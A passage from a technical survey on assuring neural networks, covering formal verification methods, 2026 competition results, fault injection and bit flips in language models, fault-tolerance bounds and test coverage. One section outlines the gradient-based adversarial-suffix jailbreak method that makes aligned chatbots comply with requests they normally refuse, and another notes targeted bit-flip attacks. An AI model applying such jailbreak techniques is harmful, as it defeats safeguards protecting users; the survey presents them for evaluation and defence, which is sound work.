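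Intervals happened to give the exact lowest score at a, because h1 is smallest and h2 is largest at the same corner. They do worse on the sum h1 + h2 over the whole unit square. Since h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 1, intervals bound the sum by 3. But the sum never reaches 3, because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 0) and h2 reaches 1 only at (0, 1). The bound is loose because the interval method bounds each unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x1 and x2.

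A zonotope keeps some of that information. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the set of points Aν + a, where a is the centre, A is a matrix of coefficients and each entry of ν lies between −1 and 1. For the unit square, write x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·n1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·n2, with n1 and n2 between −1 and 1. The first hidden unit then receives 0.5 + n1 − 0.5·n2 and the second receives 0.5·n2 − 0.5·n1. When we add the two, n2 cancels and the sum lies between 0 and 1, whereas intervals would give −2 to 3. Each ReLU that might be on or off adds another entry to ν. A tool can limit the number of entries to save time, but this loosens the bounds.

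Linear bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN uses, bounds each unit's output above and below with linear functions. A ReLU needs approximation only when its input u can be either negative or positive. If u ranges from l < 0 to m > 0, ReLU(u) is at most m·(u − l)/(m − l), a line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and at least αu for any α from 0 to 1. The tool adjusts the α values by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound it can.

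Over the unit square, this gives h1 ≤ 2·(2·x1 − x2 + 1)/3 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ (5·x1 − x2 + 7)/6, which is at most 2, the true maximum. For h1 + 2·h2, intervals give an upper bound of 4 and the linear formulas give 7/3, but the true maximum is 2.

If bounds like these are tight enough, they prove that the property holds for every input in the region. If they are too loose, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence that the property fails. A verifier that stops at this point is incomplete. Albarghouthi admits that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but says they work well in practice. He also describes a theoretical result that every network has a close imitation for which intervals are precise enough, although the imitation is probably exponentially large. A more practical approach is to train the network so that loose bounds suffice, and several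 competition benchmarks use networks trained this way.

Bounds alone leave many properties unsettled. SuperSimple proved 544 properties on the regular benchmarks, 27% of the winner's 1,982. On ACAS Xu, it settled 49.5% of the problems by either proof or counterexample.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can tighten the bound on h1 + h2 by splitting the problem on the sign of x2 − x1. If x2 is at most x1, the second unit is off and the sum is h1, which is at most 2. If x2 is greater than x1, then 2·x1 − x2 is less than x1, so h1 is below 1. Since h2 is at most 1, the sum is below 2. The two cases cover every input, and (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so the maximum is 2, not 3.

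Bounding h1 + 2·h2 takes one more split. When x2 is greater than x1 and the first unit is on, the expression simplifies to x2, which is at most 1. When the first unit is off, it equals 2·(x2 − x1), which is at most 2.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier bounds the whole region, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the region and bounds each part. It drops every part where the property holds and splits the others again. It stops when no parts remain, which proves the property, or when it finds a counterexample. Such a verifier is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. If it runs out of time with parts remaining, the property is undecided, however many parts it has cleared.

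Tools can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Splitting inputs works for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is impractical for images with thousands of pixel values. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Only ReLUs whose sign is uncertain need splitting, so networks that compute the same function can be easier or harder to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to have more uncertain ReLUs while computing the same outputs. α,β-CROWN still solved all of the benchmark's 120 problems, and SuperSimple solved 43.3%.

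Reluplex instead tries to postpone splitting. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables in a set of linear constraints and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits only on a ReLU that keeps needing repair. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors.

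### Randomized smoothing

Case splitting gets slow on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and building a new classifier around it. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most frequent answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every input within the radius

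R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and R is a straight-line distance. The guarantee works because a small shift in the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the leading answer can't suddenly lose its majority.

With σ = 0.25, the example network answers A on about 96% of noisy copies of a. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 noisy copies and the network answers A on 959. A standard confidence bound then gives p ≥ 0.936 with 99.9% confidence, so R = 0.25·1.52 = 0.38. The tester can state with the same confidence that the smoothed classifier answers A for every input within 0.38 of a. This result doesn't apply to the original network, so relying on it means deploying the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

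Results in straight-line distance are also hard to compare with results in the maximum norm. If each of d input numbers changes by r, the straight-line distance is r·√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so guaranteed robustness within a straight-line distance of 0.5 covers changing all of them at once by only 0.009 each, or about 2.3/255.

### Where the tools stood in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, but their table lists thirteen tools. The numbers are consistent if one counts teams by affiliation, since Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

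On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets 100 and the others get a proportional score. With 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, the maximum was 2,400. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6), NeuralSAT (1,725.5) and NNV (1,149.5). The top three finished in the same order on the extended track's six benchmarks. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

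The penalty of 150 points for a wrong result, against 10 points for a right one, visibly affected the ranking. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 problems but got one wrong, so it finished behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and got none wrong. NeuralSAT solved 963 of safeNLP's 1,080 problems, but 86 incorrect results reduced its score there to zero. If it had reported "unknown" on those 86, it would have beaten PyRAT to third place by about one point.

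| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 76.2% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| ViT (images, small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
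| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. VGGNet16 has the largest network by far, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

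A tool can solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, so a high share of solved problems doesn't mean that the networks are robust. In the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. In the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of the 152 problems it solved, which helps to explain why SuperSimple did almost as well.

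The designers also chose many of the problems for their difficulty. They removed CIFAR-100 images that a basic linear-bound method could verify, so 80% probably understates what α,β-CROWN would achieve on ordinary images. For ViT they removed both the easy cases and nearly all images on which PGD had found a counterexample, which makes wrong proofs hard to expose. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No counterexample contradicts ACT's ViT results, but it gave ten incorrect or unsupported results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is somewhat suspect.

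The competition's scores don't measure how much the tools improved in a year. The winner took about 98% of the available points in both years, but each year's points depend on that year's best tool, and the number of regular benchmarks rose from 16 to 24. The organisers have suggested using fixed benchmarks to track progress. Several organisers enter their own tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the totals.

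### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

At ε = 0.32, the example network's score at the worst corner is exactly 0. Because of rounding, a computer may get a tiny positive or negative number instead, and its sign determines the answer. The 2025 organisers had this problem when the same counterexample broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of results counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, whose "holds" results are based on sampling.

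Under the 2026 rule, a near-miss keeps its points but can't overturn another tool's proof, which removes much of this sensitivity. A property proved in exact arithmetic might still fail when the network runs on a real processor. PyRAT's developers claim that its bounds account for rounding on ordinary processors, but their 2026 entry ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* verifies the program that runs the network, including its floating-point rounding. It provides 912 verification problems in C and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. The networks have up to 170,000 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than VGGNet16.

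Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported result. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is no such check when a verifier only reports that a property holds. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues address this in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* with a small program that checks a verifier's proofs. They have proved that the program itself is sound.

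Their checker relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. Suppose someone claims that h1 + h2 exceeds 2 when the second unit is off, so that 2·x1 − x2 > 2. Adding twice x1 ≤ 1 to −x2 ≤ 0 gives 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 2, which contradicts the claim. The certificate consists only of the multipliers 2 and 1, which are far easier to check than to find. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool.

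### Language models

Large language models commonly have billions of parameters, many times more than the largest network in the competition. Most are transformers, and the competition's ViT benchmark shows how hard even tiny transformers are to verify. Its networks have two or three layers, three attention heads and a simplified normalisation step. They classify small images in which each pixel value may change by at most 1/255. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on bounds for GPT-style models.

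The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to verifying networks that process language. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. To create a property, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways, converted every version and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the classifier labels the whole box correctly. It proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662.

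Neither result carries over directly to sentences. A new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Local robustness is also hard to define for a chatbot. Text has no natural ε, and there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The postcondition would need a formula that defines a harmful reply, which no one has.

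Testers search for inputs that make a model fail. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues adapted gradient search to text. Their program appends a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse. It uses the gradient to choose possible replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by complying. Strings that they found using openly available models also worked on several commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see.

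Such a string is a real counterexample, because anyone can send it to the model and read the reply. It shows that training the model to refuse did not make it refuse reliably. If a developer then trains the model against known strings and a new search finds no counterexample, that result is much weaker evidence, because the search has covered almost none of the possible strings. The tester also needs a person or another model to decide which replies are harmful, and a mistake can lead the tester to miss a failure or report a false one.

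## Assuring resilience to faults in hardware and software

The engineer's second question was whether the example network's answer changes if a memory fault corrupts one of its weights. A network is failure-resilient if, given correct inputs, its output stays acceptable despite faults in the hardware or software that runs it. Resilience tests vary the network while keeping the input fixed, which is the reverse of robustness tests.

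### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the original defect or disturbance, such as a flipped bit in memory. An error is a wrong value that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure occurs when an error reaches the system's output. If a flipped bit changes the weight of h1 in the score from 1 to −1, the score at point a becomes −1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = −2.0 instead of 1.0, which is an error. The answer then changes from A to B, which is a failure. If the network were part of a car that compared several camera frames before braking, one wrong answer might be only an error.

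A fault model is a description of the faults a test covers. Most studies of neural networks use transient faults, or soft errors, in which a high-energy particle or a change in voltage or temperature flips a bit without damaging the hardware. The disturbance is brief, but a flipped bit in a stored weight stays wrong until it is overwritten. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell that always reads 0, affects every run. Software faults are mistakes in the program, and testers imitate them by changing the code, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minus. Zhang and Li describe a study in which researchers injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driving program. The researchers first used a hazard analysis to identify unsafe scenarios, which reduced the number of faults they had to try.

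Some bit flips are deliberate. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses certain rows of memory until bits in nearby rows flip.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of a fault into three groups. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. Silent data corruption is a wrong output without any warning. A detected unrecoverable error stops the program, usually with a crash. Another part of the system can detect a crash and switch to a backup, but silent corruption produces no signal to trigger the switch.

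### How an injection campaign works

Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so testers inject them. The tester first runs the network without faults and records its outputs. Then the tester draws a fault at random from the fault model, choosing which value to corrupt, which bit to flip and when. The tester runs the network with that fault, compares the output with the recorded one and notes the outcome. The tester then restores the original value and repeats this with newly drawn faults, usually hundreds or thousands of times. The comparison is valid only if fault-free runs always give the same output for the same input, so testers of language models turn off random word selection.

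On the example network, a very small campaign might look like this:

| Fault | Score and answer at a | Score and answer at b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, A | −1.1, B |
| Weight of h1 in the score changes sign | −2.0, B | −1.1, B |
| Weight of h2 in the score changes sign | 1.0, A | 0.1, A |

Two of the four fault injections change the network's answer. The sign of h1's weight makes no difference at b because h1 is 0 there, and the same is true of h2's weight at a. A tester who used only a would wrongly conclude that the network tolerates a fault in h2's weight.

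Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels at which testers can inject faults. Algorithm-level tools change weights or intermediate values in the network's own code, which is fast but leaves out everything else the processor does. Instruction-level tools change the values that individual processor instructions use, including the memory addresses they calculate. Microarchitecture-level tools simulate the chip. They are the most accurate, but they can be orders of magnitude slower than a real chip, and they need design details that manufacturers rarely publish for their latest chips.

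Large networks have too many possible faults to test them all, so testers estimate a failure rate from a sample. If a share p of n independent injections causes failure, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 26 collapses in 500 trials on a small language model, which gives an estimate of 5.2% and an interval from about 3.3% to 7.1%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many trials. Repeated injections on one question also give a less precise estimate than the same number spread over different questions, because their outcomes are correlated.

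Fault injection gives the probability that a fault will cause a failure. The number of failures per year is this probability multiplied by how many faults occur per year in the actual machine, but injection doesn't measure that rate.

### Bit positions and number formats

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For 2.0, the exponent field is 128 and the fraction is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit, bit 30, changes the field to 0, and the number becomes 0. If this happens to the weight 2 in the first hidden unit, h1 drops to 0 at a, the score is −0.5 and the answer changes to B.

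The weight has only 32 bits, so a tester can flip each one in turn and run both inputs. Seven of these 64 runs change an answer. For input a, only flipping the sign bit or bit 30 changes the answer. For input b, flipping any one of bits 25 to 29 changes the answer, because it raises the weight to 32 or more. With a weight of 32, h1 is 32·0.2 − 0.8 = 5.6 and the score is 5.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the network answers A. Flipping any one of the 23 fraction bits changes neither answer, because it raises the weight to 3 at most.

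Bit 30 is usually more destructive than this. It is off for numbers between 0 and 1, and switching it on multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. Chai and colleagues traced one wrong output to an intermediate value of about 0.2 that had become 6.8 × 10³⁷. When they deliberately flipped bit 30, silent corruption reached 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. For bits 0 to 12, it stayed below 1%. The sign bit was also much less harmful than bit 30, possibly because these models, unlike the example network, rescale the values in later steps.

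Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the same pattern in float16, a 16-bit format. They tested Microsoft's language model Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy fell from 84.00% without faults to 62.79% with flips in bit 14, the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so it would add a sixteenth of the 21.21-point loss, or 1.33 points, to the average loss. The average loss over randomly chosen bits was 1.29 points, so bit 14 alone could account for all of it.

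Huang, Di and Li rank number formats from most to least resilient as small integers, float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16. The exponent explains much of this order. Float16 has five exponent bits, so one flip can multiply a small value by 65,536. Bfloat16 has eight, as the 32-bit format does, but only 16 bits in total, so a random flip is more likely to hit an exponent bit. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and flipping its top bit changes it by 128 steps out of 256.

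### Studies of language models

Most earlier work was on other kinds of network. According to Zhang and Li, a group led by Li built a fault injection tool for graphics processors and tracked errors through twelve general programs. The group then studied chips designed to run neural networks and found that resilience depended on the data type, the values, the reuse of data and the types of layer. Vialatte and colleagues showed that a larger network can make up for faulty computations, though it also needs more computations.

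Huang, Di and Li built LLMFI, a tool that injects faults into language models at the algorithm level. They tested three openly available models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped a single bit, either in an intermediate value (a computation fault) or in a stored weight (a memory fault). They repeated the injection ten times for every question. The experiments took about 3,000 hours on graphics processors.

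They also controlled when the fault occurred. A language model first processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache, a stage called prefill. It then generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time. On multiple-choice questions, the first generated token is the answer, so faults after it did almost no harm.

The largest average drop across the three models was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers. Memory faults tended to do more damage on the longer answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with computation faults during prefill and 38.23% with memory faults. A computation fault may disappear after one step, but a corrupted weight affects every later token.

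The location of the fault also mattered. These models consist of about 30 similar blocks in sequence, and faults in the last three or four did the most damage, since fewer layers remained to dampen them. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was a layer that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Huang, Di and Li conclude that compressing layers amplify errors and expanding layers dilute them. This is plausible, but they compared only a few types of layer.

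Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. On ARC, a set of science questions, memory faults during prefill lowered one such model's score by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for a conventional model from the same series. Many of the flipped weights were in experts that the model didn't use. However, the small component that selects the experts is very sensitive, and a single error there can send a token to the wrong experts.

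The losses of five points or less exclude the effects of faults that crash the program, because LLMFI changes only weights and intermediate values. Chai and colleagues injected faults at the instruction level into six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault ended abnormally, and their figures for individual bit positions suggest that most of these were crashes. Faults in integer instructions mainly caused crashes, because programs use integers to calculate memory addresses. Faults in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent corruptions.

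With eight faults in a run, the share of abnormal runs rose to 85.6%, which Chai and colleagues describe as severe degradation. The faults don't appear to make each other worse, since this is almost exactly the share expected if they acted independently. If each fault has a 78.3% chance of doing no harm, all eight are harmless in 0.783⁸ = 14% of runs, which leaves 86% abnormal.

The two studies also measure damage differently. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent corruption, even if the answer is still correct. Huang, Di and Li count correct answers, so a changed but equally good sentence does not lower the score, and 21.7% and 5.01 points are therefore not directly comparable. Chai and colleagues also tested only individual questions that the models had answered correctly without faults, and used a single passage for some tasks, so their comparisons between tasks are fairly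 weak. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family on some tasks and worse on others.

Both studies inject faults into finished models. A fault during training could last longer, because a wrong update changes the weights, later updates build on them, and the developer may save the result as the finished model. Chai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues on silent corruption in the training of language models, but don't examine it in their own experiments. Comparing the output with a fault-free run is also harder in training, because it requires repeating the training.

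### When one bit is enough

Large networks have many more weights than they seem to need, and Liu and Chen found that this redundancy usually, but not always, absorbs random faults. They flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a language model with about 125 million parameters and 8-bit weights, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of text get worse. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 it exceeded 100, which they counted as a collapse, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

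Liu and Chen flipped bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000, which in a model of this size probably means more than 100,000 flips per trial, so these trials don't measure the probability that a single flip causes a collapse. But Liu and Chen also replayed individual flips from some of the collapsed trials, one at a time, and some of these flips reproduced the collapse on their own.

In the cases they traced, the corrupted weights all multiplied the same intermediate value, which reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by Δw changes its product with a value x by x·Δw, so the same flip changed the result at least 30 times as much as it would have in a weight that multiplied one of the ordinary values.

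Random trials rarely flip the bits that do the most damage, but an attacker can search for them. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an attack that reduced the accuracy of an image classifier, ResNet-18, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. Another attack reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. A low failure rate in random trials is therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand faults chosen by an attacker.

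### Detecting and containing faults

A range limit is a check that a value lies between the smallest and largest values it should ever take. Li and colleagues' proposals for neural-network chips included detectors of this general kind, which look for symptoms of an error. In the example, h1 never exceeds 2 when the network works properly, so a range limit on h1 would catch the five harmful flips at b, where h1 is at least 5.6. It would miss both harmful flips at a, where h1 drops to 0, because 0 is a normal value.

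Some systems reduce an excessive value to the limit instead of raising an alarm. That wouldn't correct the answer at b, because reducing h1 to 2 gives a score of 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, and the network still outputs A. Checking each value takes only a couple of comparisons, but if the limits come from sample runs rather than a proof, unusual but valid inputs can trigger false alarms.

Checksums can detect wrong values within the normal range. Most of a network's computation is multiplying a matrix of inputs A by a matrix of weights W to get Y = A·W. The sum of the rows of A, multiplied by W, should equal the sum of the rows of Y. In the example, a and b add up to (1.1, 1.1). Applying the first hidden unit's weights to this sum gives 2·1.1 − 1.1 = 1.1, which matches the total of the 1.5 it receives for a and the −0.4 it receives for b. If a fault in the multiplication turns 1.5 into 0.5, the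 totals no longer match.

This check can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory. With 0 in place of 2, the hidden unit receives −0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −1.1, and the summed inputs also give 0·1.1 − 1.1 = −1.1. The results agree because both calculations read the same bad weight. To detect the error, the system needs a checksum of W saved while W was correct. Because of rounding, the two totals also seldom match exactly, so the system has to tolerate small differences and will miss small errors.

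Huang, Di and Li applied checksums only to layers that compress their input or keep it the same size. This prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task, while covering 31% to 32% of the matrix multiplication. They estimated the overhead by counting arithmetic operations and didn't time it. As they point out, checksums also add memory accesses, and memory often limits a language model's speed, so the true reduction in overhead from checking only some layers could be smaller.

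In another defence, the model generates its first token twice and starts again if the two differ. This caught 82.20% of the computation faults that reduced accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache that both attempts used.

A third proposal, using 8-bit integers in the most sensitive layers, is harder to justify. On ARC, it raised Phi's accuracy under faults from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 85.20% to 84.39%. Average accuracy would improve only if faults affected more than about 39% of questions on ARC, or about 31% on BoolQ. Real hardware is far more reliable than that, so the method makes sense only if accuracy under faults matters much more than accuracy without them.

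Selective hardening protects the parts where faults do the most harm. Li and colleagues proposed strengthening only certain latches, the small circuits that hold bits inside a chip. In the example's weight of 2, hardening only seven of the 32 bits, 25 to 31, would prevent every change of answer at a and b. Other inputs might require hardening more bits. Many memory chips already correct single flipped bits, but not every part of a graphics processor has this protection, and it can fail when two bits flip in the same value. Two flips in the same weight reduced Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks to 61.92%, compared with 63.97% for one flip.

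Liu and Chen's defence reduces the unusually large values that amplify faults. It multiplies a layer's inputs by a matrix Q and its weights by the transpose Qᵀ, chosen so that Q·Qᵀ is the identity matrix. The layer's result stays the same in exact arithmetic, but Q spreads each large value over many positions. For example, spreading a value of 6 evenly over four positions gives four values of 3. Liu and Chen saw no collapses in 1,000 random trials, so the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. On a recent graphics processor, the method made prefill 5.2% to 14.1% slower and later tokens 0.5% to 9.8% slower. The method covers only one class of weights, and Liu and Chen don't claim that it protects the rest of the model.

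Once a system has detected a fault, it can reload the weights if it has a clean copy. For systems without one, Karamat and colleagues propose making each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measuring how much the model's error changes. They suspect the block whose adjustment changes the error most. Reducing that block's contribution can limit the damage without retraining, although it doesn't restore the original weights.

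### Redundant networks and common causes

The traditional protection against faults is to run several copies of a system and take a majority vote. If three networks each fail 1% of the time, independently, two or more fail together about 0.03% of the time, but running all three takes roughly three times the computing.

This calculation assumes the networks fail independently, so it ignores common cause failures. If a single event disables all three networks 0.1% of the time, the total failure rate rises to about 0.13%, more than four times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth or fifth network would hardly reduce it.

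Exact copies of a network share almost everything, so a corrupted weight file copied to three machines produces the same wrong answer on all three. Deliberately diverse networks are less likely to share such a weakness, but they may still use the same power supply and software library. A bug in that library can affect all of them, even if they were trained differently.

Defences that use fewer resources have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The two attempts at a first token use the same cache, and the two sides of a checksum comparison use the same stored weights. An engineer who relies on any of these comparisons should list what the two sides share and protect it separately.

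### A bound on failed neurons

A fault-injection campaign can miss the worst combination of faults. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that could lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of 50 lost neurons, and a complete test would have to try each combination on every input.

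El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a bound that makes such a test unnecessary for one kind of fault. They assume that a crashed neuron sends 0 to the next layer. Take a network with one hidden layer whose neurons send values between 0 and 1. Suppose its output is always within ε′ of the correct value, and its users can accept an error of ε. If w is the largest output weight, ignoring signs, then the output stays within ε after any f neurons crash, as long as

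f ≤ (ε − ε′)/w.

Each crash removes one neuron's value times its weight, a product of at most w, from the output. So f crashes add at most f·w to the original error of ε′. With ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.04 and w = 0.01, the network tolerates any six crashes.

In deeper networks, a crash also disturbs the neurons in later layers. For two hidden layers with f₁ and f₂ crashed neurons, the output changes by at most

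f₁·K·w₂·(N₂ − f₂)·w₃ + f₂·w₃.

Here N₂ is the number of neurons in the second hidden layer, w₂ is the largest weight between the hidden layers, w₃ is the largest output weight, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function. Each further layer multiplies the effect of an early crash by another such factor, so the bound can become very loose in deep networks.

The output of a ReLU neuron has no fixed upper limit, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use the largest value that the neurons in a particular network produce. In the example this is 2, and the largest output weight is 1, so one crash can change the score by at most 2. The score always lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so this bound cannot rule out a changed answer for any input. The answer at a does change to B if h1 crashes. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui explain that a network can tolerate crashes only if it has more neurons than it needs.

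Suppose we replace each hidden unit with ten identical copies and give each copy a tenth of the original output weight. The network computes the same score, but one crash now changes it by at most 2·0.1 = 0.2. The score at a is 1.0, so the answer remains A after any four crashes. This bound covers all 4,845 ways of losing four of the 20 units, so we don't need to test any of them. The network actually tolerates any six crashes at a, because each copy of h1 contributes only 0.15 there.

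Researchers have tried to make such results less pessimistic. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the largest weights with average ones and checked the resulting estimate on small random networks and classifiers of handwritten digits. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound for neurons that crash at random with a small probability, in layers where neighbouring neurons behave alike. These results describe random losses better, but they don't cover an attacker who chooses which neurons crash. The worst-case bound covers both that attacker and a single event that causes all the crashes, provided that no more than f neurons crash.

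A guarantee for crashed neurons, which send 0, doesn't cover a flipped exponent bit, which can make a neuron send an enormous value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron if that neuron can send any value. Limiting the range of values helps. If the system keeps every hidden value in the widened example between 0 and 2, a faulty unit can't shift the score by more than 0.2. The answer at a then stays the same with any four faulty units, as long as the limits themselves still work.

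## Measuring how complete a set of tests is

The engineer's third question was whether tests a and b, one for each answer, are enough for the example network. Both tests pass, but the network gives the wrong answer on about 10% of the unit square. At (0.35, 0.3), for instance, x1 is larger, so the answer should be A. But h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0, so y = −0.1 and the network answers B. A useful measure of test completeness would show that a and b are incomplete.

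### From lines of code to neurons

Programmers usually measure completeness with code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that they exercise. A line that no test has run could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are complete, because a line can work for one value and fail for another.

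Statement coverage doesn't reveal gaps in a neural network's tests. The code runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single run executes practically every line. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that almost every test also exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons' values change. Researchers have therefore defined coverage in terms of those values.

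Test completeness is unrelated to the completeness of the verifiers described earlier, which prove or disprove only the properties that someone has chosen. Such a verifier could prove that every input within 0.3 of a gets the answer A and still miss the failure at (0.35, 0.3), which is outside that region.

### Coverage of single neurons

The oldest criterion is neuron coverage:

NC = (neurons whose value exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

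With the threshold t at 0, a activates the first hidden unit and b activates the second, so these two tests achieve 100% neuron coverage without finding a failure. The failing point activates only the first unit, as a does, so adding it to the tests doesn't change the coverage.

Full coverage is also easy to reach on larger networks. Usman and colleagues measured neuron coverage for ResNet20, an image classifier, on its standard test set. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, although the network misclassified 31.3% of the images. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage was only 13.99%. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and there is no obvious way to choose the threshold.

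DeepGauge, a 2018 set of criteria by Ma and colleagues, divides each neuron's values more finely. The tester first records the lowest and highest value of every neuron on the training data, then splits that range into k equal sections. For N neurons, k-multisection coverage is

KMNC = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k·N).

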